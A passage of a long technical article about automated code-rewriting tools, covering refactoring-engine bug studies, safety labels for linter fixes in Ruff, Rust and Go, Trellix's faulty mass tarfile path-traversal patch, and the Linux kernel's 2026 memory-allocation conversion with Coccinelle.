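The engine under test refactored each program, and a tool called SafeRefactor compared the two versions. If the new version compiled, SafeRefactor looked for methods with the same signature (name, parameters, return type and so on) in both versions, generated random tests that called them, and ran the tests on each version. This is a form of differential testing. For the example above, SafeRefactor generated 78 tests in two seconds, and 64 of them passed before the refactoring and failed after it.

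The researchers tested 29 refactorings, ten each in Eclipse and JRRT and nine in NetBeans, another Java editor. They report 153,444 transformations and 120 bugs, of which 57 caused compilation errors and 63 changed behaviour:

| Engine | Compilation bugs | Behaviour bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse 3.7 | 16 | 18 |
| NetBeans 7.0.1 | 29 | 22 |
| JRRT, first version | 11 | 13 |
| JRRT, second version | 1 | 10 |

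The researchers counted bugs by cause, and one bug could affect many programs. Eclipse's Push Down Method produced 1,267 compilation failures, but the researchers counted only two bugs because the error messages followed two templates, ignoring names. Behaviour changes produce no error messages, so the researchers grouped them by hand, looking for patterns such as a change from `super` to `this`. This took about two hours per refactoring. The figure of 63 bugs therefore depends partly on their judgement about which failures had the same cause.

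Soares and Gheyi also report 43,235 failures with compilation errors and 27,597 with changed behaviour. These totals combine four tool versions, each of which received the same set of programs, so dividing them by 153,444 would not give a failure rate.

JRRT's developers fixed the bugs they had accepted in the first version, then released a second. The researchers found almost no compilation bugs in it, but they still found ten behaviour bugs. Eclipse's developers had known since 2004 that adding a parameter to a method could change which method a call reaches, and that bug was still open. For renaming, they had chosen a simpler check that warns the programmer when related classes contain a method with the same signature.

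SafeRefactor probably also missed some bugs. It calls only methods whose signatures are unchanged, so it tests a moved or renamed method only if an unchanged method calls it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which automatically generated tests missed more than half of the refactoring faults the researchers had planted.

### When the checks pass and the edit is wrong

Some of these bugs come from incorrect rules for writing the new code rather than from missing preconditions. In *Code Transformation Issues in Move-Instance-Method Refactorings*, Kim, Batory and Gligoric examined a refactoring that moves a method from one class to another, using the then-latest versions of four Java environments. They listed 20 preconditions for it and found that Eclipse checked 18, Oracle's JDeveloper 11, IntelliJ IDEA 9 and NetBeans 8. They do not claim that the list is complete, and a check that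 exists may still be incorrect. But all four environments also had incorrect rules for writing the new code, which could change a program's behaviour.

Suppose that a method `m` of class `A` takes an object of class `B`, and a programmer moves `m` to `B`. The two objects have to swap places at every call:

```java
new A().m(new B());    // before
new B().m(new A());    // after
```

In a method call, Java evaluates the object before the dot, then the arguments. The original line therefore creates the `A` and then the `B`, while the new line creates the `B` first. This makes no difference in most programs, but if each constructor takes the next number from a shared counter, each object gets the number the other would have had in the original.

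Other rules changed how many objects the program creates. If `m` uses nothing from class `A`, all four environments drop `new A()` from the call, so whatever its constructor did, such as opening a file, no longer happens. When the programmer moves `m` through a field, `new A().m()` can become `new A().b.m(new A())`, which creates two objects instead of one. Worse, NetBeans passed `this` in place of `new A()`, so the moved method changed the wrong object even if the constructors did nothing unusual.

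Moving a method also caused trouble with `null`, which a Java program can pass as an argument to mean no object. A method that never uses the argument runs normally before the move, but afterwards the program calls the method on `null` and crashes. Eclipse, IntelliJ and JDeveloper checked for calls that contained a literal `null`, but NetBeans did not. Variables that may hold `null` are harder to detect, and only Eclipse warned about them in some cases.

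Kim and colleagues propose to store each value in a variable before the call, in the original order:

```java
A a = new A();
B b = new B();
b.m(a);
```

Alternatively, the engine can leave a short method in `A` that passes each call on to `B`. The calls then stay unchanged, which is attractive when there are thousands of them, but a `null` argument would still cause a crash inside the short method. The researchers had reported 25 bugs in Eclipse's version of this refactoring since 2012. Fifteen of them changed program behaviour, and Eclipse's developers had fixed six of the 25.

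### What users reported

Generated programs reveal what can go wrong, but they may contain combinations that nobody would write. Wang and colleagues instead studied problems that users had run into. They collected 1,651 reports of fixed bugs from the issue trackers of Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans, removed irrelevant and duplicate reports, and kept 518 that included a program to reproduce the bug.

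In 242 of these, the engine produced code that did not compile, and in 106 the engine crashed. In 66, the refactored program compiled but behaved differently. The rest were mostly lesser faults, such as misleading warnings, lost comments and half-finished edits. Behaviour changes may be underrepresented, because a user notices a compilation error immediately but may never connect a wrong result with an earlier refactoring.

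For 326 reports from Eclipse and IntelliJ, the researchers could determine the cause from the developers' fix. They attributed 165 bugs to incorrect transformations and 62 to incorrect preconditions. Most of the others came from mistakes in analysing types or data flow. Of the 43 bugs in this group that changed behaviour, they attributed 21 to transformations and nine to preconditions, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues found. The two causes aren't always distinct, however, because developers can often fix the same bug either by correcting the edit or by preventing the tool from making it. The researchers classified each bug by the fix the developers chose.

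Eclipse's Inline Method refactoring replaces a call with the body of the called method. Java's `synchronized` keyword stops two threads from running a method on the same object at once. When Eclipse inlined a `synchronized` method, it left out the keyword, so the inlined code ran without the lock. A single-threaded test might well pass on such code.

The researchers then checked whether each engine's old bugs also occurred in the other two. They chose ten bug-prone refactorings that all three engines support and repeated the steps from the reports by hand in the 2024 versions. They found 130 new bugs, 83 in NetBeans, 34 in IntelliJ and 13 in Eclipse. They tried the most programs on NetBeans, because 449 of the 518 reports came from Eclipse and IntelliJ, but this alone can hardly explain so large a gap. When they wrote the paper, they had submitted 21 of the bugs, and developers had fixed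 seven and confirmed three more.

The three engines come from different teams, so these are not copies of one faulty rule. People who write rules for the same language often seem to overlook the same cases.

Developers did not always agree that a behaviour change was a bug. IntelliJ can store the value of an expression in a variable and replace every occurrence of the expression with that variable. The researchers tried this on a program that called `foo("hello")` four times:

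```java
static String foo(String str) {
    return str + ":" + arr[i++];
}
```

Each call adds one to `i`, so the original program printed `hello:1`, `hello:2`, `hello:3` and `hello:4`. After the refactoring, it called `foo` once and printed `hello:1` four times. Eclipse's developers had fixed the same problem by checking whether the expression has side effects. IntelliJ's developers declined to fix it, replying that "it is the user's responsibility to decide whether it is safe or not". That answer is defensible when a programmer is looking at four lines, but it would not work for a bulk edit, where nobody looks at most of the changes.

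### Newer tests, with language models

In a follow-up paper, *Testing Refactoring Engine via Historical Bug Report driven LLM*, Wang, Xu and Tan (2025) used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to write variations on programs from five old bug reports. The variations revealed 18 new bugs in Eclipse and IntelliJ, of which 17 were compilation errors and one was a failed refactoring.

None changed behaviour, but this is weak evidence that the engines had improved. The method checked for code that did not compile, warnings that only one engine gave, and differences between the two engines' output. It did not run the programs, so it would have missed any behaviour-changing edit that both engines made identically.

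*Bugs in the Shadows* (2025) used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find type errors that Python refactoring tools had introduced. In *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026) looked for mistakes that don't cause type errors. They gave a language model 217 edits that Rope, a refactoring library, had made to a text-processing project, and asked it whether each one preserved the code's behaviour. They checked its answers, grouped the failures and reported 13 bugs, 12 of which Rope's developers accepted.

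One of the bugs involves `WordList`, a list class that converts each string added to it into a `Word` object. Its own `extend` method adds several items and converts each one. When a programmer asks Rope to inline `extend`, Rope deletes the method. A later call to `extend` still runs, because Python's built-in list has a method of that name, but the built-in method doesn't convert the strings. The program continues with plain strings in the list, and an error may appear much later or never.

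Gheyi and colleagues tested models on 226 known bugs from Java editors. GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% on its first run, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B recognised 80.5%. Since every case was a real bug, these figures do not measure how often the models would flag a correct edit as a bug.

### How often ordinary use goes wrong

None of these counts measures how likely a particular refactoring is to break a program. Soares and colleagues deliberately generated programs with features that had caused trouble before. Wang and colleagues started from reports of failures, and nobody knows how many successful refactorings there were over the same years. Gheyi and colleagues cite a test on five large open-source projects that found 77 bugs in Eclipse, which shows that the problem also occurs in real programs.

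In *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?*, Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues studied the history of three Java projects, Apache Ant, ArgoUML and Xerces. They used a tool to find refactorings by comparing 63 releases, and kept 12,922 after checking the results by hand. They then traced each line repaired in later bug fixes back to the change that had last touched it. In 1,616 of the 10,969 refactored classes (15%), a change traced this way fell between the same two releases as the refactoring.

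Some refactorings did worse than this average. The figure was 79 classes out of 374 for Extract Method, which moves part of a long method into a new one, and six out of 15 for Pull Up Method. Fifteen classes are too few for a reliable rate, and all six affected classes came from Xerces.

The 15% comes from a sample of every refactoring visible in the releases, whether made by hand or with an engine, so it is not an error rate for refactoring tools. The change that led to a fix may also have been a different edit to the same class. In most releases, refactored classes were no more likely than others to contain a change that led to a fix, but where there was a clear difference, they were more likely to. The researchers also found that programmers who pulled a method up often altered it slightly to suit all the subclasses, which an engine would not have done, and that this sometimes caused the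 bug.

A low failure rate is reassuring for a single refactoring, especially if the programmer looks at the result, but a fixer that edits a whole repository needs a much lower rate.

### Safe and unsafe fixes

Many fixers are part of linters, programs that scan code for mistakes and outdated style. A linter can apply hundreds of rules to every file in a project with one command. Since nobody will review each change, the linter's developers judge each rule's fix in advance and label it.

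Ruff, a widely used linter for Python, has two main labels. According to its documentation, a safe fix should preserve what the code does when it runs, while an unsafe fix may change that or delete comments. Ruff applies only safe fixes unless the user adds the option `--unsafe-fixes`. One unsafe fix speeds up code that copies a whole collection into a list just to get the first item:

```python
try:
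    first = list(users)[0]        # the fix writes next(iter(users))
except IndexError:
    first = None
```

The two expressions give the same result unless `users` is empty. In that case, the old one raises an `IndexError`, which the code handles. The new one raises `StopIteration`, which the code doesn't handle, so the program stops instead of continuing.

Ruff can also label each use of a fix separately, so some fixes that are normally safe are labelled unsafe where they would delete a comment. This works like a mild precondition, because Ruff skips the edit by default but lets the user apply it anyway. A project can change the labels for individual rules in its settings.

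The Rust compiler attaches suggested edits to many of its errors and warnings, and its developers give each suggestion one of four levels of applicability:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `MachineApplicable` | The edit is what the programmer intended, or it keeps the code's exact meaning |
| `MaybeIncorrect` | The edit should give valid code, but the programmer may have wanted something else |
| `HasPlaceholders` | The programmer must fill in missing parts |
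| `Unspecified` | Nobody has classified the suggestion |

The command `cargo fix` applies only suggestions labelled `MachineApplicable`. It then recompiles the code, and if the edits caused errors, it restores the old version and asks the user to report a bug.

Rust's top label applies to an edit that either preserves behaviour or is clearly what the programmer meant. The second condition is sensible for code that does not compile, which has no behaviour to preserve. For code that already runs, it allows an edit that changes the program in a way its author would presumably welcome.

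### Go's modernizers

Go 1.26, released in February 2026, rebuilt the command `go fix` around modernizers, fixers that replace older ways of writing something with newer language and library features. The release notes state that these fixes should not change what a program does and ask users to report any that do. Go's developers left three modernizers out of the default set because they could not fully meet that standard:

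| Modernizer | What it does | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| `appendclipped` | Replaces some uses of `append` with `slices.Clone` or `slices.Concat` | Whether an empty result is `nil` |
| `slicesdelete` | Replaces an `append` idiom for removing items with `slices.Delete` | Leftover items in the underlying memory, which the new function clears |
| `bloop` | Updates the loop in a speed test | The measured speed |

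The first of these can alter a program's output. A slice is Go's version of a list, and an empty slice may or may not be `nil`, Go's value for "nothing here". Both have length zero, and most code treats them alike. Programmers used to copy a slice by appending its items to a `nil` slice, and `appendclipped` replaces this with a call to `slices.Clone`:

```go
tags := []string{}                    // empty, but not nil

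c := append([]string(nil), tags...)   // before: c is nil
c := slices.Clone(tags)               // after: c is empty, but not nil
```

If `tags` has any items, the two versions give the same result. If it is empty but not `nil`, `append` returns the `nil` slice it started with, whereas `slices.Clone` returns an empty slice that is not `nil`. If the program then sends `c` to another program as JSON, a common text format for data, Go's standard JSON package writes a `nil` slice as `null` and any other empty slice as `[]`. A receiver that tests for `null` to see whether an article has tags would start to treat articles without tags as if they had some.

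The new code is arguably better, since a copy of an empty list ought to be an empty list, but a fixer advertised as preserving behaviour should not make that change. A type checker would not catch the change, because both versions of `c` have the same type.

A safety label records the judgement of the people who wrote and reviewed the rule. They usually support it with tests on short examples, but these, like Eclipse's 3,000 tests, cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Automatic checks add a little more protection. Ruff discards its edits if they leave a file with invalid syntax, and `cargo fix` checks that the result compiles, but neither check would detect a `null` that had become `[]`. Each project's own tests and users have to find such changes. Go's editor tool, gopls, had already offered `appendclipped` and `slicesdelete` before the developers disabled them by default. This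 prevented new edits of this kind but did not change code that people had already converted.

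## The tarfile security patch sent to more than 61,000 projects

Between the autumn of 2022 and January 2023, the security company Trellix sent a patch to 61,895 open-source projects. Its scanner had found that they unpacked archives in a way that let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. Trellix's software added a check to each project's code and submitted the change to the maintainers for approval. Trellix used the same few lines everywhere, so every copy of the check had the same fault.

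A patched program should refuse malicious archives and unpack all others as before. Differential testing with ordinary archives could not have revealed the fault, because a correct check and a faulty one both accept them.

### How an archive gets out of its folder

A tar archive packs many files into one. Each packed file, called a member, has a name, and Python's `tarfile` module joins that name to the folder that the programmer has chosen:

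```python
with tarfile.open("photos.tar") as tar:
    tar.extractall("/srv/photos")
```

When a program extracts a tar archive into `/srv/photos`, a file named `cat.jpg` ends up at `/srv/photos/cat.jpg`. In a path, `..` means the folder above, so a file named `../app/main.py` ends up at `/srv/app/main.py` and replaces any file already there. Security researchers call this path traversal.

CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, lists the weakness as CVE-2007-4559. GCVE's *CVE-2007-4559* (2007) gives its publication date as August 2007. Python's developers added a warning to the documentation instead of changing the module, according to PortSwigger's *Python path traversal bug from 2007 still present in 350k open source*.

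Trellix's researchers found the weakness in 2022 while investigating something else, and at first thought it was new. Trellix's *Tarfile* describes how they used it against Spyder, a programming environment for scientists. They made an archive in Spyder's format for saved data. When a user imported it, the archive overwrote one of Spyder's program files, and the researchers' code ran the next time Spyder started. The researchers estimated that 350,000 open-source projects contained the weakness.

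Lars Gustäbel, who used to maintain `tarfile`, thought Trellix was blaming the wrong program. According to TechTarget, he wrote that the demonstration revealed a vulnerability in Spyder, which used the module in ways that the documentation strongly discouraged. If he was right, each project's developers had to protect their own code. Trellix set out to help them.

### Scanning, patching and sending

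Trellix divided the work into a patching phase and a pull request phase. GitHub, which hosts the projects, supplied a list of repositories and files that contained `import tarfile`. Trellix's software then copied each repository and ran a scanner called Creosote on it.

Creosote parses Python code into a syntax tree and looks for method calls named `extract` or `extractall`. It checks whether the nearby code opened an archive for reading, or whether the call is in a loop over an archive's members. It labels the line vulnerable, probably vulnerable or potentially vulnerable, depending on how many of these signs it finds. The tree contains no types, so Creosote, like 2to3, has to rely on names and context.

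When Creosote found the weakness, the software patched the file. It saved a diff (a record of the changed lines), the original file and some details about the repository, then deleted its copy of the repository to save space. SC Magazine's *More than 350K open source projects impacted by old Python module bug* reported that Trellix had 11,005 patches ready by September 2022.

In the second phase, the team reviewed the stored diffs. The software made a new copy of each project on GitHub and replaced the old file with the patched one if nobody had changed the file since the scan. It then opened a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers can merge into their code or decline.

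Trellix writes that it automated most of the process "except for quality control", while PortSwigger's *More than 61,000 vulnerabilities patched and counting* describes quality control as the project owners' job. Neither account gives the number of diffs that a person read closely, though the number may not have mattered much. A reviewer could find that the software had put the check in the wrong place in some project, but the check itself was the same each time, so a reviewer who thought it correct in the first diff had no reason to doubt it in the next.

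The maintainers may not have examined the patch closely either. One replied to TrellixVulnTeam's pull request, *Patching CVE-2007-4559*, by asking it to make the project's automatic tests pass and remove some trailing spaces. Both requests were fair, but neither concerned the logic of the check.

### The inserted check

A user named Kasimir123, presumably Trellix's researcher Kasimir Schulz, published the skeleton of the patch on GitHub. In a slightly shortened form, it looks like this:

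```python
def is_within_directory(directory, target):
    directory = os.path.abspath(directory)
    target = os.path.abspath(target)
    return os.path.commonprefix([directory, target]) == directory

def safe_extract(tar, path="."):
    for member in tar.getmembers():
        if not is_within_directory(path, os.path.join(path, member.name)):
            raise Exception("Attempted Path Traversal in Tar File")
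    tar.extractall(path)
```

The project then calls `safe_extract` where it used to call `extractall`. The new function works out the path where each archive member would be written, using `abspath` to remove any `..`. If any path is outside the chosen folder, the program stops with an error before unpacking anything.

The fault is in the call to `os.path.commonprefix`. This function compares two strings one character at a time and returns the part that they share at the beginning. It takes no account of where one folder name ends and the next begins. A similar function, `os.path.commonpath`, compares whole folder names. The table shows what each returns when a program unpacks three different members into `/dest`:

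| Member's name | Where it would land | `commonprefix` returns | `commonpath` returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/dest/notes.txt` | `/dest` | `/dest` |
| `../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | `/` | `/` |
| `../dest2/notes.txt` | `/dest2/notes.txt` | `/dest` | `/` |

The check accepts a member if the result equals `/dest`. With `commonprefix`, it correctly accepts the first member and rejects the second, but it also accepts the third, because the text `/dest2/notes.txt` begins with `/dest`. It would reject the third as well if it used `commonpath`.

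With this fault, an attacker can reach only files and folders that are next to the chosen folder and whose names begin with its name. That can still do harm. For example, if a website unpacks each customer's uploads into a numbered folder, a customer whose folder is `/uploads/user1` could upload an archive that writes into `/uploads/user10`. The attack is much harder if the program unpacks into a temporary folder with a random name, because the attacker has to put the folder's name into the archive in advance.

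### Comments on the skeleton

One of the programmers who commented below the skeleton during the campaign, jowagner, pointed out that `getmembers` has to go through the whole archive before the program can unpack anything. This is slow for a large archive, and it will probably fail for one that arrives as a stream from another program, because a program cannot read a stream twice. The patch could therefore break a program that had only handled harmless archives. Kasimir123 replied that each maintainer would have to weigh security against performance.

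On 4 November 2022, nsoranzo reported a more serious problem. A tar archive can get a file past the check by using a symbolic link, an entry that points to another place on the disk. Suppose an archive contains a link `foo` that points to `/tmp`, followed by a file `foo/bar`. The check runs before the link exists, so it accepts `/dest/foo/bar` as an ordinary path inside `/dest`. Python then creates the link and writes `bar` through it into `/tmp`. The standard `tar` command refused to unpack the same archive.

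This gap is wider than the one left by `commonprefix`. The link can point to any folder the program can write to, and the attacker does not need to know the name of the destination. Changing `commonprefix` to `commonpath` would not close this gap, because every name in the archive is inside the chosen folder.

By 15 November, another commenter, mara004, had noticed what looked like an automated mass submission of the patch. Schulz later said that sending the requests took about three months. Trellix finished in January, so most of the requests probably went out after nsoranzo's warning. On 23 January 2023, Trellix announced that it had patched 61,895 projects.

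Commenters found the prefix fault by accident. On 26 February, mara004 called the skeleton bloated and proposed a shorter version, which tested whether one path started with the text of the other. The next day jowagner replied that this would accept `/dest2` as part of `/dest`. On 2 March, mara004 realised that the longer code did the same thing, and asked whether it should use `commonpath` instead. The skeleton had been public for at least four months by then. The mistake was easy to see in the short version, which plainly compared text, but the longer version called a function from Python's own path library, so it looked as if its author had thought about paths.

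### A fault copied from pip

Kasimir123 described the skeleton as "Based off of code from pip's". Pip, the standard program for installing Python packages, had used the same check since 2019. The comment of 2 March also mentioned pip, but pip's code did not change for almost three more years.

Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, announced the fault in pip on 2 February 2026 as CVE-2026-1703. In *Limited path traversal when installing wheel archives*, Larson (2026) rates it low severity because a malicious package normally cannot use it to overwrite files the computer will run. The repair, shown in openSUSE's *CVE-2026-1703.patch*, replaces `commonprefix` with `commonpath` on one line. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-1703* (2026) gives the fault low priority, and in May it still listed many Ubuntu releases as vulnerable.

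The check copied from pip mattered less there than in many of the projects that received it. Someone who installs a malicious package will usually go on to run it, so a misplaced file adds little to the danger. A website that unpacks archives from strangers never intends to run their contents, so it relies on the check much more. Copying from pip seemed sensible because many people use it and many programmers have read its code, but years of use in pip were weak evidence that the code was good enough for such a website.

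In *Deprecate confusing APIs like os.path.commonprefix()*, Larson (2026) blames the confusion on the function's place in `os.path`, Python's library for handling paths. It has been there since at least 1991. In 2002, a programmer complained that the location had misled him for a long time, and in response Python's developers added a note to the documentation that the function works one character at a time. In 2013, a security audit found the same mistake in SecureDrop, which news organisations use to receive documents from whistleblowers. People also reported it in Python's own standard library in 2020 and 2022.

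In *Deprecate os.path.commonprefix*, ProgVal (2017) asked Python's developers to make the function print a warning because people could easily confuse it with `commonpath`. (Larson writes that this request led to the creation of `commonpath`, but ProgVal mentions that Python 3.5 already had it.) The developers agreed nine years later. A change dated 5 February 2026 in CPython, Python's main repository, deprecates `commonprefix` from version 3.15, which means it still works but programmers should stop using it. Larson wrote the change, *gh-74453*, with two co-authors, and it lists the function among features with no removal date.

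The linter Ruff can now replace `commonprefix` with `commonpath` automatically, but it labels the fix unsafe. Astral's *os-path-commonprefix* explains that some programs use `commonprefix` on strings that are not paths, such as version numbers, for which `commonpath` would be wrong.

`commonprefix` has a misleading location, but it works as documented. The fault was therefore in the code that Trellix had pasted into each project, not in the function it called, so no single repair could fix every copy.

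### Requests sent and requests merged

"In the end, we were able to send out 61,895 pull requests," Schulz said at ShmooCon, a security conference, according to ReversingLabs. Project owners could accept or reject the changes, and Trellix's announcement does not include the number who accepted. Schulz mentioned some pushback and said that many notable projects had accepted the patch and thanked the team. Other descriptions were less exact. Trellix wrote in the headline of its announcement that it "patches" 61,000 projects, and Computer Weekly's *Trellix automates patching for 62,000 vulnerable open source projects* reported that the company and GitHub had "fixed" 61,895 projects.

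Other campaigns give a rough idea of how many such patches maintainers accept. Jonathan Leitschuh, whose work inspired Trellix's, sent 1,596 pull requests to projects that downloaded software over an unprotected connection. Maintainers merged or accepted about 40% of them, according to *Scaling the Security Researcher* (Leitschuh, 2022). *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) describes a later campaign against a different path traversal weakness. Maintainers accepted 46 of its 433 pull requests and closed 24, and four more projects wrote their own repair, so about 11% of the projects were repaired.

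If maintainers merged Trellix's patch at rates between these two, between 7,000 and 25,000 projects added the faulty check. The true figure may well be lower, because Trellix chose projects that contained a certain piece of code, and many of them were probably no longer maintained.

In February 2026, Larson searched GitHub for Python files that contained the name `is_within_directory` and got about 2,700 hits. If every hit were a merged patch, the merge rate would be 4.4%. But some hits must come from pip's own code or from other programmers who chose the same name, and the search misses projects that merged the patch and later removed or renamed the function. The faulty check is probably now in thousands of files at most.

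Larson also tested how the most popular packages on PyPI, Python's public package index, used `commonprefix` and found none of them vulnerable, though he does not specify how many he tested. He advised projects that had adopted Trellix's function to switch to `commonpath`.

### pyLoad, dbt-common and patool

Security advisories for three more Python packages followed in 2026. In each case, a check based on `commonprefix` let an archive write into a neighbouring folder:

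| Package | What it is for | Severity | Corrected in |
|---|---|---|---|
| dbt-common | Shared code for dbt, a tool that prepares data for analysis | Low | 1.34.2 and 1.37.3 |
| pyLoad | Downloading files | Moderate | 0.5.0b3.dev97 |
| patool | Packing and unpacking archives | Medium | 4.0.5 |

The closest match to Trellix's patch is in pyLoad. GCVE's *GHSA-MVWX-582F-56R7* (2026) reproduces the faulty code, whose main function has the same arguments, in the same order and with the same default values, as the one in Trellix's skeleton. The error message also has the same wording, "Attempted Path Traversal in Tar File", though pyLoad's adds the number CVE-2007-4559. Somebody almost certainly adapted the skeleton, but it is unclear from the advisory whether the code came from one of Trellix's pull requests or a developer copied it from GitHub.

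pyLoad's developers had already written a correct version of the check. While repairing a different vulnerability, they added a function called `is_within_directory` to a file of shared tools, `fs.py`, and this one used `commonpath`. But the code that unpacked tar archives was in another file, `UnTar.py`, which had its own private copy of the old function under almost the same name. The developers left that copy unchanged, so NVD's *CVE-2026-35592 Detail* (2026) classes the earlier repair as incomplete. An attacker could put a malicious archive on a file-hosting site and wait for a pyLoad user to download it. If the user had switched on automatic unpacking, the archive could overwrite files in neighbouring folders, including other users' downloads.

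The evidence for dbt-common is weaker. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29790* (2026) dates the advisory to 5 March, about a month after pip's. The faulty function is named `safe_extract`, as in Trellix's skeleton, but the advisory does not reproduce its code, and other programmers could easily have chosen the same name. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2440* (2026), an archive unpacked into `/tmp/packages` could write into `/tmp/packagesevil`. The advisory compares the fault to pip's and links to pip's fix, so the developers may have found their mistake by reading about pip's.

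*CVE-2026-29509*, by Sonali Sood of CodeAnt AI, the security company that found the fault in patool, quotes the faulty code. The function that compares the two paths matches Trellix's line for line, but it also matches pip's. In Trellix's version, the function around it refuses the whole archive if one member looks unsafe, whereas patool's unpacked the safe members first and then reported the others. The name of patool's surrounding function, `safe_extract`, suggests that it came from Trellix, but patool's author could have taken the comparison from pip and written the rest.

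According to OSV's *CVE-2026-29509*, the fault in patool affects only Python versions before 3.12, because on newer versions patool uses Python's built-in check. The repaired code for older versions uses `commonpath` and also calls `realpath`, which follows symbolic links that are already on the disk. But if the check runs before unpacking, `realpath` cannot follow a link that the archive has yet to create.

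So pyLoad very probably has Trellix's code, patool may have it, and the evidence for dbt-common is little more than a shared name. None of the three advisories mentions Trellix. They are evidence that the mistake spread widely, but only weak evidence that one campaign caused all of it.

### A partial check or none

Trellix's check did stop the attack the researchers had demonstrated against Spyder. Before the patch, an archive could use `..` to reach any folder the program could write to. Afterwards, an attacker had to use a symbolic link or find a neighbouring folder with a suitable name, and an archive made for the original attack would usually fail. Leitschuh similarly argued that even an imperfect bulk pull request "still, hopefully, hardens the software".

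Maintainers could also decline the patch. In its standard message, preserved in TrellixVulnTeam's *CVE-2007-4559 Patch*, Trellix encouraged them to use "this patch or your own solution". A maintainer who rejected the code still learned about a 15-year-old weakness that many maintainers had never heard of.

These are good arguments for sending a patch, but they are weaker as a defence of the one Trellix sent, because comparing paths correctly would have taken no more work. The function needed was in the same library and had been there since Python 3.5. Handling symbolic links would have taken more work, but a commenter had described that problem when most of the requests were probably still unsent.

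Maintainers could decline the patch, but that did not protect them much either. Trellix ran the campaign partly because many open-source projects lack staff and resources, and a maintainer with little time is unlikely to find a mistake that pip's developers had missed. A partial check can also do harm, because maintainers who have merged a function called `safe_extract` have less reason to look at the problem again and may start to accept archives from people they would not have trusted before.

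The commenter mara004 argued in November 2022 that patching thousands of projects with the same boilerplate was not a proper solution, and that Python itself should offer a simple way to unpack archives safely. *Policies for tarfile.extractall, a.k.a. fixing CVE-2007-4559*, a proposal to Python's developers, took the same view. It came from someone who had to repair the weakness on his employer's systems and wanted to do it inside Python "so everyone can benefit". The resulting filter, which `tarfile` applies while it unpacks, became a standard part of Python in version 3.12, where patool now relies on it.

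Trellix may deserve some credit for the repair in Python itself. Schulz told PortSwigger that discussions at ShmooCon had created "new momentum" for one. The filter has been on by default since Python 3.14, so a project that still contains Trellix's faulty check also gets a stricter one on those versions. On older versions, the faulty check may be the only one.

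## The Linux kernel's 2026 memory-allocation conversion

In February 2026 the developers of Linux used a tool to change almost 20,000 places where the kernel, the core of the operating system, allocates memory. Nearly all of the edits were correct. But the edited code called new functions, one group of which always failed, and at least some kernels built from the new code did not start. The faulty code was in a single header file, unlike Trellix's check. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what goes into it, fixed the fault about four hours after he merged the conversion.

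### Coccinelle and semantic patches

Coccinelle is a rewriting tool for C, the language of most of the kernel. Its rules are called semantic patches. An ordinary patch lists the lines to remove from a file, marked with a minus sign, and the lines to add, marked with a plus. A semantic patch looks much the same but contains metavariables, so it applies to any code of the right form. A simplified rule for the 2026 conversion would be:

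```
@@
type TYPE;
expression FLAGS;
@@
- kmalloc(sizeof(TYPE), FLAGS)
+ kmalloc_obj(TYPE, FLAGS)
```

The lines between the `@@` markers declare the metavariables. `TYPE` matches the name of a type, and `FLAGS` matches any expression. Coccinelle parses the code before matching, so spacing and line breaks make no difference. Unlike 2to3, it can also read header files to find out how a variable was declared, so a rule can be limited to variables of certain types.

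A rule may contain several alternatives, which Coccinelle tries in order. If code matches an alternative with no plus or minus lines, Coccinelle leaves that code unchanged and does not apply the later alternatives to it. Rule writers can therefore write preconditions by putting the cases to skip before the general edit.

Kees Cook, who works on protecting the kernel against memory errors, had used Coccinelle on the whole kernel before. One of his earlier commits replaced calls whose size was written as a multiplication, such as `a * b`, with calls that take the two numbers separately.

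### From sizes to types

Kernel code traditionally allocates memory by calling `kmalloc` with a number of bytes and some flags. The function returns the address of the memory, or `NULL` if the allocation fails. C allows a program to store this address in any kind of pointer, so if a programmer passes the size of the wrong structure, the compiler reports no error, and the kernel may later write past the end of the allocated memory.

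Cook's new function `kmalloc_obj` takes a type instead of a size and returns a pointer to that type, so the compiler can check that the types on both sides of the assignment match. Before converting the kernel, he had to fix code where they didn't match. Cook (2026) told Torvalds in *kmalloc_obj branch for v7.0-rc1* that this took four kernel releases. Most of the mismatches were harmless, such as two different structures that had the same size, but in one case the code allocated too little memory.

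The conversion made three kinds of edit. The first two examples come from Cook's conversion commit and the third from the kernel's networking code:

```c
// a single object, before
aper = kmalloc(sizeof(*aper), GFP_KERNEL);
// after
aper = kmalloc_obj(*aper, GFP_KERNEL);

// an array, before
coverage.base = kmalloc_array(MAX_COVERAGE_ENTRIES,
                              sizeof(struct coverage_entry), GFP_KERNEL);
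// after
coverage.base = kmalloc_objs(struct coverage_entry,
                             MAX_COVERAGE_ENTRIES, GFP_KERNEL);

// a structure with a flexible array, before
return kmalloc(struct_size_t(struct flush_backlogs, w, nr_cpu_ids), GFP_KERNEL);
// after
return kmalloc_flex(struct flush_backlogs, w, nr_cpu_ids, GFP_KERNEL);
```

A flexible array is an array at the end of a structure, and the program chooses the array's length when it asks for the memory. In the third example, `w` gets one item for each processor. Programmers can mark a flexible array with the name of the field that stores its length, so that other code can check whether it is reading past the end of the array.

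Unlike the other two functions, `kmalloc_flex` also filled in the length of an array that had such a mark, after checking that the length would fit in its field. A one-byte field can hold numbers up to 255, so if a program asked for 300 items, the field would end up containing 44. `kmalloc_flex` was supposed to print a warning and return `NULL` instead.

### What Cook's script skipped and what he built

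The conversion changed 8,007 files, adding 19,980 lines and deleting 20,838. Cook included the script in the kernel source, with the comment "Confidence: High" near the top. The comment was fair for the rule, which did what he intended almost everywhere, but it was not evidence that the new functions worked.

Most of the script consists of exclusions:

- It skipped memory for integers, characters, strings and pointers to integers. Cook had found that many of these needed individual checking.
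- It skipped any call whose result went into a pointer to an integer type, or into a pointer to such a pointer.
- It skipped `sizeof(void *)`, because someone had to work out in each case which type the code really meant.
- It skipped the kernel's `tools` and `samples` folders.

Cook was still adding to this list on 9 February, when he asked Torvalds to accept the new functions and the script. The weekend before, he had found a problem with `wchar_t`, a character type, in the code for IBM's s390 mainframes, so he excluded that type too.

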